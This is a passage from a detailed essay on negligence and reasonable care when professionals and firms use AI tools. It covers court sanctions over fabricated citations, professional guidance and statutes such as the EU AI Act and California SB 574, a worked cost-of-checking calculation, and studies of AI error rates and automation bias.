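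A policy does not excuse the person who signs, as the lawyers in *LNU* found when they cited their firm's ban on AI. It also does not protect the firm from vicarious liability. If Reeves's citations had lost a client money, the client could have sued Butler Snow without criticising its policy. The sanctions rulings therefore make a policy look more protective than it would be in a negligence claim.

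Most of the evidence that has helped lawyers shows what they did after the error. Butler Snow paid another firm to check its team's work, and 28 lawyers went through more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings without finding another fabrication. Judge Manasco gave this as a reason for not suspending the three men. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California refused to sanction a lawyer who had promptly corrected her brief and assured the court that her firm had acted to prevent a repeat. However, Ridgeway paid the same fine as McClinton, even though she had checked every citation in her side's filings after the judge's order.

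Correcting an error promptly may limit the client's loss, but it does not show that the firm took care beforehand. Richards Layton's earlier training is more relevant to that question. Approved tools have helped less in showing care. Williams used legal research software, but the judge found that she knew it was not designed to cover Mississippi law. A firm that approves a tool should therefore specify which tasks it suits, and its staff still need to check the output.

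A firm also needs a way to know whether people follow its policy. Lunsford said he had never received a request to use ChatGPT for research. That could mean that nobody on his team wanted to use it, or that people used it without asking. He would have learned more by checking a sample of finished work.

### A junior, a contractor and an AI tool

As in *LNU*, a partner who signs a brief containing an invented case is responsible to the court for it, no matter who or what supplied the case. The duty to supervise and liability for negligence depend more on who did the work.

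Under Rule 5.1, the partner is expected to train, question and correct a junior lawyer. If the junior was careless, the firm is vicariously liable. The partner has less control over a contractor's daily work, so reasonable supervision depends more on choosing a competent contractor, giving clear instructions and checking the result. Firms are not usually vicariously liable for independent contractors, so the client would have to base a claim on its contract with the firm or on the partner's own carelessness.

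If the partner took the case straight from an AI tool, no junior or contractor could have been careless, because only the partner was in a position to check it. Rule 5.3 is hard to apply to the tool because the rule concerns the conduct of people, but the partner's duty of competence still applies. The partner cannot verify this by asking the tool whether the case is real, because the tool's confirmation may be false.

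A colleague's record of accurate work is also weaker evidence than it used to be that their current work is accurate. Lunsford trusted Reeves because, in more than ten years, he had never known Reeves to add an unchecked citation. But Reeves had changed how he found cases and had not told Lunsford. Past accuracy is reassuring only if the person still works the same way, so a partner should ask whether anyone used AI and who has read the sources.

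Outside law, a consultancy partner who approves a client report could often reasonably rely on a trained junior who confirms having read the sources, while personally checking only a few. The same could apply to a contractor who has agreed to verify the sources. Relying on AI output that nobody has checked would be much harder to justify. In *Johnson*, all three lawyers had assumed they could leave the checking to someone else, so the most useful lesson from the case is to give a named person the job of checking each document's sources, and to tell that person.

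A consultancy should also be able to produce the kind of records Vice Chancellor Will demanded. *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly*, by the law firm Steptoe, treats her demands as a checklist for other law firms, and a claimant's lawyers would probably ask a consultancy for similar documents. The duty to notice an opponent's errors has no close equivalent outside court, where few organisations have an opponent paid to look for mistakes in their reports.

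## How professional guidance and statutes shape reasonable care

In the sanctions cases, the law firms had written their own AI policies. Professional bodies, regulators and legislatures also write rules about AI, and these can affect a negligence claim. A rule may be evidence of what a competent professional does, a statutory duty whose breach counts as negligence, or a term of a contract. It may also create a safe harbour, which protects an organisation that has taken specified steps.

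### How an outside rule enters a claim

Courts usually treat professional guidance as evidence of the standard of care. RICS, the professional body for chartered surveyors, tells its members that a judge is likely to take its professional standards into account. A surveyor who ignored its standard on AI would struggle to show that a responsible body of professional opinion supported that conduct, as *Bolam* requires. The judge still decides what reasonable care required, and may conclude that the breach of the guidance was trivial or that the guidance set a higher standard than the law does.

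A statute can have a stronger effect than professional guidance. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights that New York law required. Judge Cardozo held that the unexcused lack of lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of negligence for the jury to weigh. California courts instead presume negligence, and the defendant can rebut the presumption.

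The doctrine of negligence per se applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect the kind of person who suffered it. English law imposes a similar limit on claims for breach of a statutory duty. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had not fitted the pens that the law required for carrying animals, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claim failed because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, a client who lost a case because of an invented citation could not rely on a rule against typing client secrets into a chatbot. English courts also ask whether Parliament intended to let individuals sue over the breach. If it did not, the breach is at most evidence of negligence.

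A contract can set a stricter standard than negligence law. If a consultancy promises its client that a person will read every source in a report, it breaks that promise by leaving one unread, even if checking a sample would have been reasonable. Contracts also divide responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the UKJT's barristers expect contracts to remain the main way of doing so. A developer might, for example, make the deployer responsible for testing and continuing oversight. Someone outside the contract who is injured is not bound by it, but may be able to use it as evidence that the deployer had considered the need for testing.

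Safe harbours against negligence claims are rarer. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A business that follows a recognised security framework can use its compliance as a defence to a tort claim over a data breach.

### When following a rule is not enough

Most safety rules set a minimum. A court will treat compliance as evidence of care, but it can still find that a reasonable organisation would have done more. Suppose a surveying firm has followed every step in the RICS standard, but its staff have noticed that the valuation tool overprices flats above shops, a fault the standard could not have covered. The firm would be careless to keep using the tool for those flats without correcting for the error.

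Breaking a rule is sometimes excusable, especially when obeying it would be more dangerous. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people who were walking along a New York highway on the side prohibited by statute. They had chosen it because traffic was much heavier on the other side. The court held that they were not negligent as a matter of law. A hospital might have a similar excuse if a doctor began treating a suspected stroke before a second reviewer was free, even though the hospital's guidance called for a second review of every AI alert. The hospital's position would be stronger if the doctor had recorded the reason at the time.

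### What the professional documents require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024, explains how the association's model conduct rules apply to generative AI. The State Bar of California gives more recent advice in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bar first published this guidance in November 2023, and its board approved the current version on 14 May 2026, according to the bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources*.

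The RICS standard, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Surveying Practice*, took effect in March 2026. RICS can discipline surveyors who break it, but a court hearing a negligence claim may depart from it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents in October 2026. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. They are not binding unless the committee that drafts the civil procedure rules puts them into a practice direction.

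The Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, issued guidance in June 2025 on using AI tools and documenting that use. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted recommendations on AI in April 2024. Neither document creates new binding duties.

These bodies broadly agree about who is responsible. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) finds that the RICS standard, the Council's interim report and a Law Society paper on AI agents all state that professionals remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their work, whether or not they used AI. The documents differ more on how to check the work, whom to tell and what to write down.

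| Document | Checking output | Telling clients or the court | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | As much as the tool and task call for | Tell clients who ask, and clients facing a significant decision that AI will influence | No general duty |
| State Bar of California | Review and correct all output used in legal services | Consider telling the client; obey court disclosure rules | No general duty |
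| RICS standard | Judge whether output is reliable; sample it where volumes are high | Tell clients in writing beforehand | Register of AI systems; written decisions on reliability |
| Civil Justice Council report | Existing duties of accuracy | Declarations from witnesses and experts, none from lawyers in general | No general duty |
| Financial Reporting Council guidance | Auditor still needs sufficient evidence | No general duty to tell the client | Enough for another experienced auditor to follow the work |
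| Federation of State Medical Boards | Doctor needs a reason for following a recommendation | Be open with patients | Reasons for departing from a recommendation |

The two American legal documents differ most on how much AI output lawyers must check. Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts, and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the rest. The California guidance states that lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Taken literally, that requirement would remove much of the benefit of using AI to sort a hundred thousand emails. A court deciding a malpractice claim over such a task would probably find Opinion 512's approach closer to reasonable care, at least if missing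 a single document would do little harm.

Opinion 512 says that competent lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but need not be experts. The State Bar of California adds a duty to exercise independent judgment over the tool's output. It says that lawyers must keep control of strategy as well as catch invented citations. It also expects them to reassess a tool periodically, since updates can change how it behaves.

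Both documents say managers should set clear policies on AI and train their staff. California's also says junior lawyers should refuse an instruction to use AI in a way that would breach their own duties. That advice would have been relevant to Cranford, who filed a partner's invented citations in *Johnson*. The guidance calls for more oversight of AI agents as their autonomy increases, and it prohibits lawyers from letting an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own.

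The clearest rule is the RICS requirement that surveyors tell clients about their use of AI, but breaking it will seldom be enough for a negligence claim. A client who would have accepted the use of AI loses nothing by not being told, and if the valuation is wrong, the error causes the loss. Failing to tell the client matters more when the client would have refused or asked for extra checks. It can also breach a contract, as it may have in Deloitte's case, where the client had agreed only to AI tools for analysing code.

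The Civil Justice Council thought lawyers did not generally need to declare their use of AI, provided that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for the document. It was more concerned about evidence. Because a witness's own words matter at trial, it recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements (Legal Futures, 2026, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*). Experts could use AI in that way but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. A British judge has since told expert witnesses to be transparent about using AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

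Northern Ireland has gone further than England and Wales. Its Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, has issued a practice direction on AI for all civil proceedings in its main courts, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*. A tribunal can also impose requirements in a single case. In *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), a tax tribunal ordered enhanced verification after it found inaccuracies in case summaries that AI had clearly prepared, Hill Dickinson reports.

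The Federation of State Medical Boards' guidance comes closest to describing negligence. It warns that a doctor who carries out an AI recommendation without an independent reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. That patient would have no loss to claim for, but a licensing board could still act. Doctors who depart from the recommendation should record why, which protects those who were careful. If a patient sues over a missed diagnosis and the doctor's notes don't include a reason for overriding the software, the software's correct warning may be the most persuasive evidence in the case.

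Binding international auditing standards already require auditors to keep working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did and why. The Financial Reporting Council's guidance applies that rule to AI tools. When the Council reviewed how the six largest firms approved such tools, it found that they did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality. Without that measurement, a firm that could prove it had approved a tool would find it harder to prove that the tool worked.

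### Whether professions set the bar too low

Professional bodies represent the people who would have to pay the damages, so their guidance may set the standard too low. *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984) shows how a whole profession can accept an obvious risk. Solicitors in Hong Kong routinely handed over the purchase money for a property in return for a promise from the seller's solicitor to send the documents later. One solicitor took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, held that the lender's solicitors had been negligent, even though almost everyone in the profession did the same. The risk was foreseeable, and they could easily have avoided it.

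The professional documents on AI do not look lenient. California's advice to review all output is probably stricter than negligence law for many tasks. Vagueness is a bigger problem. Opinion 512 asks for an appropriate degree of verification, so a lawyer who checked very little can claim to have complied, and the judge must still decide what was appropriate. *Bolitho* and *The T.J. Hooper* allow a judge to reject a weak professional standard. A weak standard is most serious for medical claims in American states where professional custom settles the standard, since a jury there has less power to demand a better one.

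Some lawyers want firmer rules. In August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for a national framework on AI within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. California's proposed amendments to its conduct rules are more cautious. They revise only the comments that explain the rules, as Dent (2026) points out in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*.

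Guidance on AI ages quickly. California replaced its 2023 guidance after two and a half years, and the state's Supreme Court had asked the bar in August 2025 to consider addressing AI agents, according to a staff report by the State Bar of California. The Civil Justice Council remarked in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), that the capabilities of AI systems were changing rapidly.

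In the ABA's contract example, a successful test on sample contracts is good evidence about the version of the tool the lawyer tested. If the developer changes the model a month later, that test may not apply to the version the lawyer is now using. California's advice to reassess tools periodically addresses this problem. A lawyer who followed only the older opinion could point to its wording, but the court would ask what a competent lawyer knew about model updates at the time of the work.

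Courts could learn more from specific guidance than from a general instruction to be competent, but specific guidance would probably need revising sooner. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, run to 96 pages and include a separate guideline on using AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations. Such tools change every few months, so a firm should not assume that following last year's guidance on them is enough.

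### California turns guidance into law

California's Senate Bill 574 codifies guidance from the state's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026 (Law360, *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

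A California bill requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and make reasonable efforts to correct errors in what they use. It also bars them from filing any document containing a citation that they have not personally verified, even if the citation came from a colleague or an old brief (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, also lists a duty to disclose AI use in court filings among the provisions that the legislature approved.

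The duty to take reasonable verification steps would add little to a client's malpractice claim, because even without the statute the client would have to show that the lawyer's steps were unreasonable. The citation duty would help the client much more. If a lawyer files an invented case without checking it, the client could ask the court to presume carelessness without calling an expert to describe what competent lawyers do.

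That argument is untested. A court would first have to decide that the legislature wanted to protect clients as well as judges and opponents, which seems likely because clients suffer when a court throws out a brief. The lawyer could then try to rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. A lawyer misled by a faulty legal database might succeed, but one who relied on a chatbot's assurance that the case was real would not. The client would still have to prove that the citation caused a loss.

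### What European law asks of deployers

The EU AI Act regulates some organisations that use AI but do not develop it. Article 26 applies to deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Software for drafting consultancy reports or answering questions about a shop's returns policy would not normally qualify.

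A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must generally keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

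A bank would not meet Article 26's requirement for authority if it asked a junior employee to oversee a lending system but did not allow that employee to overturn the system's decisions. Nobody would have been given the power to correct an error.

These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Clyde & Co, they will generally apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2028. The stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and enforcement bodies were not ready.

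Until then, a claimant can cite Article 26 only as an indication of what a careful deployer might do. The postponement weakens that argument for duties that depend on unfinished technical standards. It is a weaker excuse for a bank that gave its supervisor no power to intervene, because the bank could have granted that power without a technical standard.

Even once its duties apply, the Act does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages. National law will determine the effect of a breach. In Germany, for example, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others liable for the resulting harm. If German courts decide that Article 26 is such a law, it will work much like an American statute under negligence per se.

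The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to defective software and AI systems. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover property or data that they use only for work.

The directive mainly applies to manufacturers, including software developers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, claimants can generally claim against an importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. An organisation that only uses someone else's system is not a manufacturer, but it can become one by presenting the system under its own name, by substantially modifying it and putting it back on the market or into use, or by developing a system for its own use.

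If a clinic uses a bought-in app that calculates too high a dose for a patient, the patient could sue the app's developer under the directive but would need another basis, such as negligence, to sue the clinic. If the clinic had commissioned the app and offered it to patients under its own brand, it could be liable as a manufacturer however careful it had been. The directive would help much less with a faulty AI-written report, because information is not a product under its recitals.

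British law is narrower. According to Clyde & Co, the UKJT's barristers think the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would cover a smart fridge containing AI but probably not an AI system supplied on its own.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have done more for people suing careless deployers. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anyone suing a deployer for carelessness must therefore rely on national rules of fault and proof, which differ between member states.

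### Colorado, Texas and the NIST framework

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious American attempt to define reasonable care for deployers. It would have required them to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. A deployer that ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact and took certain other steps would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The act would also have given a defence to an organisation that found and corrected its own violation while following a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework.

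That voluntary framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Organisations that follow it decide who is responsible for AI risks, identify those risks in each use, measure them and act on the results.

Colorado replaced the act in 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It drops the general duty of reasonable care, along with the presumption and the NIST defence. Deployers must instead tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that the law also divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination claims.

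The change makes the law easier to obey, but compliance is now less useful for judging whether a lender was negligent. Although a lender can prove that it sent a notice, the notice does not show that the lender tested its system before turning people down.

Texas law still favours organisations that follow the NIST framework. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as deploying it to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. An organisation has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

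The Texas safe harbour offers much less protection than Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas act, so the defence applies to the state's penalties and does not bar a private negligence claim. A Texan consultancy that published invented sources could still offer its NIST paperwork as evidence of care. The paperwork would help if it had led staff to test the tool and act on what they found, but it would do little to show that anyone had checked the cited sources.

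## How much checking is reasonable

Most professional guidance tells people to check AI output appropriately without saying how much checking that means, and negligence law does not fix an amount either. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and that a court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done on the task. A solicitor might reasonably skim an AI summary of a client's emails before a phone call, but should read the actual emails before telling a court what is in them.

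An organisation can take care when it chooses a tool for a task, when it checks the tool's output, and when it later watches for errors in use. Due diligence, in a broad sense, covers all three stages. The UKJT's barristers use the term mainly for vetting a system before use.

### Choosing, checking and watching

*Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) includes using an unsuitable model among the barristers' examples of professional negligence. A chatbot with no access to a legal database is unsuitable for finding cases, though it may be good at shortening a solicitor's letter. The barristers also think it careless to skip proper vetting, particularly if a system is "new, innovative, or from an untested provider" (quoted in Legal Futures). Someone must test the system on the kind of work it will do. Mandagere adds that a court may ask whether it was reasonable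 to use AI for the task at all.

Professionals should also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the tool works. This is a matter of care as well as courtesy, because people who cannot explain a tool are unlikely to know where it will fail. The barristers think, for example, that a lawyer who uses AI to assess a claim's chances of success without telling the client is likely to be in breach of duty. Telling the client would not excuse a careless assessment.

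In the barristers' view, a professional who does not oversee the tool's output "is likely to be found negligent". Oversight may include looking for bias as well as error, and the two need different checks. A recruiter who reads one rejection at a time can notice that the system has misread a CV, but has to compare results across many applicants to find out whether it rejects older applicants more often.

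Watching for errors afterwards matters because no test finds everything. Mandagere reports the barristers' view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure genuinely hard to predict. That defence gets weaker after the first complaint. An organisation therefore needs to record complaints and corrections somewhere that the people running the tool will see them, and to test again when the developer updates the model. (An AI agent that acts before anyone reads its output needs closer monitoring than this.)

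Records also help prove that the checks took place. Vos advises lawyers and judges to keep a clear audit trail of their checks, according to Hughes-Williams and Brain. Clyde & Co says clinicians should record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. That much detail seems right for a diagnosis but would be excessive for an appointment letter.

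### A calculation with invented numbers

Learned Hand's formula gives a way to decide how much checking is worth its cost. Suppose an energy supplier uses AI to answer billing complaints by letter. All the figures here are invented. It costs £3 in staff time to check a letter. A material error costs the customer £400 on average, and a checker catches 80% of such errors. The expected saving from checking one letter is

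error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error.

If 2% of letters contain a material error, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × £400 = £6.40. That is more than the £3 a check costs, so the supplier should check every letter. If only 0.5% contain one, a check saves an average of £1.60, and the formula does not require the supplier to check them all. The saving equals the cost at an error rate of about 0.94%.

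The supplier may be able to do better than checking every letter or none. Suppose the error rate is 0.5%, and a simple screen flags the 10% of letters that contain 70% of the errors, perhaps because they involve unusual tariffs or large sums. The error rate is 3.5% among flagged letters, so checking one saves £11.20 on average. Among the rest it is about 0.17%, so checking one saves £0.53. The supplier should therefore check only the flagged letters.

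| Policy, per 1,000 letters | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | £0 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Check all | £3,000 | £1,600 | £400 |
| Check flagged letters | £300 | £1,120 | £880 |

Checking only flagged letters gives the lowest combined total of checking costs and remaining losses, £1,180. About two in every thousand customers would still get a wrong letter. On this reasoning, they could not show that the supplier was careless not to check it, though they might still have a claim in contract.

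The result depends on an error rate that the supplier has to measure. If it reads 50 letters and finds no material errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6% (at the usual 95% level of confidence). To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.94%, it would need to read about 320 randomly chosen letters without finding a material error, and more if its readers miss some. At £3 each, that is under £1,000. The supplier should also keep reading a random sample of the unflagged letters, because it would not otherwise find out if the screen began to miss errors.

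Lawyers already measure the reliability of software in electronic disclosure, where it helps to sort large collections of documents for a lawsuit. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes this as a well-studied task with established methods, but finds few comparable measurements for other legal uses of AI. A supplier that had done the arithmetic beforehand using measured figures could explain why it left some letters unchecked, which is the kind of explanation a court looks for under *Bolitho*.

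### Where the calculation fails

Courts do not let lawyers reason this way about citations, and insist that they read every authority they cite. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations in a long brief would be certifying all of them while expecting that a few might be false. The supplier makes no such promise about each letter. Some of the harm, such as a false authority that finds its way into a judgment, is also hard to value in money. And while the supplier has to answer its customers, a lawyer can avoid checking a citation by leaving it out. In *LNU* the Ninth Circuit remarked that "useless bulk" in a brief only distracts the court.

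The value of a check is hard to estimate when the possible harm is rare but severe. Suppose one letter in 200,000 wrongly tells a customer who depends on a ventilator at home that the power will stay on during planned works, and the resulting loss is £2 million. That risk alone would add £8 to the value of each check, enough to justify checking every letter. If the true rate were one in two million, it would add only 80p. The supplier could not find out which rate was right by testing a few hundred letters.

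English courts decide such cases without a precise probability. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's engineer let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. The risk of fire was small, but the Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not ignore such a risk when the damage could be serious and was easy to prevent. The supplier could likewise check every letter to a household with medical equipment without estimating how often the AI gets such letters wrong.

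An average can also hide who bears the loss. An overall error rate of 0.5% could include a rate of 5% for one customer in twenty, such as those who write in poor English. Checking a letter to one of them would save £16, so checking is justified under the formula, but only if the supplier has measured their error rate separately. The average loss can also mislead, because a £400 mistake is an annoyance to one household but may leave another unable to pay the rent. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker who was already blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a metal splinter hit it. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had not given him goggles, should have considered how much worse an eye injury would be for him than for his colleagues. An organisation that knows some of its customers are vulnerable should not use the average loss for them.

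### How often the tools are wrong

In *LNU* the Ninth Circuit relied on a study by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% and 33% for two commercial legal research tools. Those rates include inaccuracies as well as fabrications. The judges called the figures the most recent independent data they knew of, but the study's queries dated from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

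*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer products on a harder task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's answered 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from its questions. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83%.

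The researchers had marked the answers against a survey that government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling. When they checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that many were provisions the government lawyers had missed, and STARA's corrected score was 92%. They did not recheck the commercial tools' answers, so those scores may be somewhat too low. Even careful specialists with plenty of time make mistakes, so a court should not expect an organisation's checks to catch every error.

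*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides the best series of measurements of fabricated citations. The study tested eight successive default versions of ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These are minimum error rates, because the study counted only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match their references, and not real cases that failed to support the point. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

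*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that real cases cited for points they do not support featured in 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list by 19 October 2026. Demir also tested how models behave when none of the available authorities is right. The models read an extract from a judgment and had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what an earlier court decided) belonged in it, or say that none did. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models, run with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models might do better. The result is still a reason not to ask a chatbot for "a case that says this" when there may be no such case.

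Demir also tried four decision models, a new type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong holding in only 30% of those questions, but declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. The two types worked better together. Accepting the best text model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct ones.

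To compare such combinations, Demir counts each needless review as 1 and each wrong citation as k, the number of needless reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. This is close to Hand's comparison. Demir knows of no measured value for k and tries 1, 5 and 10. In the energy supplier's example, an error costs £400 and a review £3, so k would be about 133. It would then be worth accepting up to about 133 needless reviews to prevent one error.

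Software that checks citations produces many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from old appeal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms implies that more than half its warnings were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, and in a document with fewer errors, an even larger share of the warnings would be false. A lawyer can use such a system to decide what to read first, but not to justify leaving the rest unread.

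An organisation cannot use any of these rates directly in its own calculation, because they vary too much with the model, the task and what counts as an error. A claimant could use them to prove that the risk was foreseeable, but the organisation needs figures from its own work to show that its checks were adequate.

### How well people check

The supplier's calculation assumed that a checker catches 80% of errors. Experiments suggest that this figure may be too high for someone checking fluent AI text. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

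The clearest evidence about professionals comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. The other doctors' figures were 84.9% and 90.5%.

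The trial had no group working without AI, and the doctors who received bad advice also received three fewer pieces of good advice, so some of the gap may reflect lost help rather than misplaced trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone reached the right answer and then dropped it after seeing the system's wrong one. Even so, the trial makes it harder for a hospital to defend a tool by saying that its trained doctors will catch the mistakes.

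People with no professional training may do worse. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants could ask a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. In another, half of the 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the other half rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

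These catch rates change the supplier's calculation. At an error rate of 2%, a checker who catches 20% of errors saves £1.60 per letter, which is less than the £3 the check costs. A checker who catches 42% saves £3.36, so the check just pays for itself. The catch rates come from puzzles, and a trained employee checking a billing letter with the customer's account on screen should do better. But if the supplier's checkers were that poor, it could not reasonably just stop checking. It would have to consider other precautions, such as a better check or keeping the AI away from complicated bills.

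The design of a review can affect how many errors it catches. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Requiring them to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions, perhaps because accepting was less work. A firm that makes reviewers rewrite everything they reject may therefore get fewer rejections. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so it would be unwise for a firm to choose its most enthusiastic AI user as the reviewer.

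Clinicians who saw an AI recommendation before forming their own view deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Asking reviewers to form a view first would reduce that effect, but it would also use up some of the time the AI saved. That makes sense for a scan or a large loan, but less sense for a routine letter.

A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a check was done well. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged AI-written statements of what code should do. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly identified a wrong statement and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In a negligence case, a record that someone approved a forty-page report in four minutes could be more persuasive than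 that person's memory of reading it carefully. An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the review queue, as the Pakistani trial did, and removing any that they miss.

### What checking would have cost Deloitte

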